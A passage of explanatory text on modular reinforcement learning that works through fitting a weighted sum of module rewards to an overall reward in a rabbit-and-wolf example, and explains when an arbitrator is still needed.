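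A designer who has an overall reward could train a single Q-learner on it instead of using modules. The modules' main advantage is that they can speed up learning. Gupta and colleagues' single network eventually did about as well as GRACIAS, but took longer. Modules can also be reused. GRACIAS learned faster when given a trained module than when it started from scratch. It also learned a good policy when all the modules were already trained and only the arbitrator had to learn.

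Sometimes an overall reward makes the arbitrator unnecessary. The designer can first check whether a weighted sum of the modules' rewards, plus a constant, reproduces that reward. This check can be applied, for example, to Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit after they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10.

| Step | Food reward | Wolf reward | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit eats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
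| Wolf catches rabbit | −0.1 | −10 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Eating changes the food reward by 1.1 and the overall reward by 0.5, so the food multiplier should be 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. A capture changes the wolf reward by 11 and the overall reward by 0.5, so the wolf multiplier should be 0.5/11, or about 0.045. The food multiplier is ten times the wolf multiplier, which exactly corrects the tenfold difference between the two reward changes. The remaining constant doesn't matter because the task never ends. With these multipliers, an agent that sums accurate Sarsa values maximises the overall reward and needs no arbitrator.

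If no weighted sum fits, an arbitrator is more useful, but the designer still has to choose the relative sizes of the numbers in the overall reward. In the rabbit example, one meal makes up for one capture. A designer who thinks a capture is as bad as ten meals are good would have to change the reward for a capture from 0 to −4.5. Q-learning modules could keep their Q-functions after this change, but the arbitrator would have to learn again.
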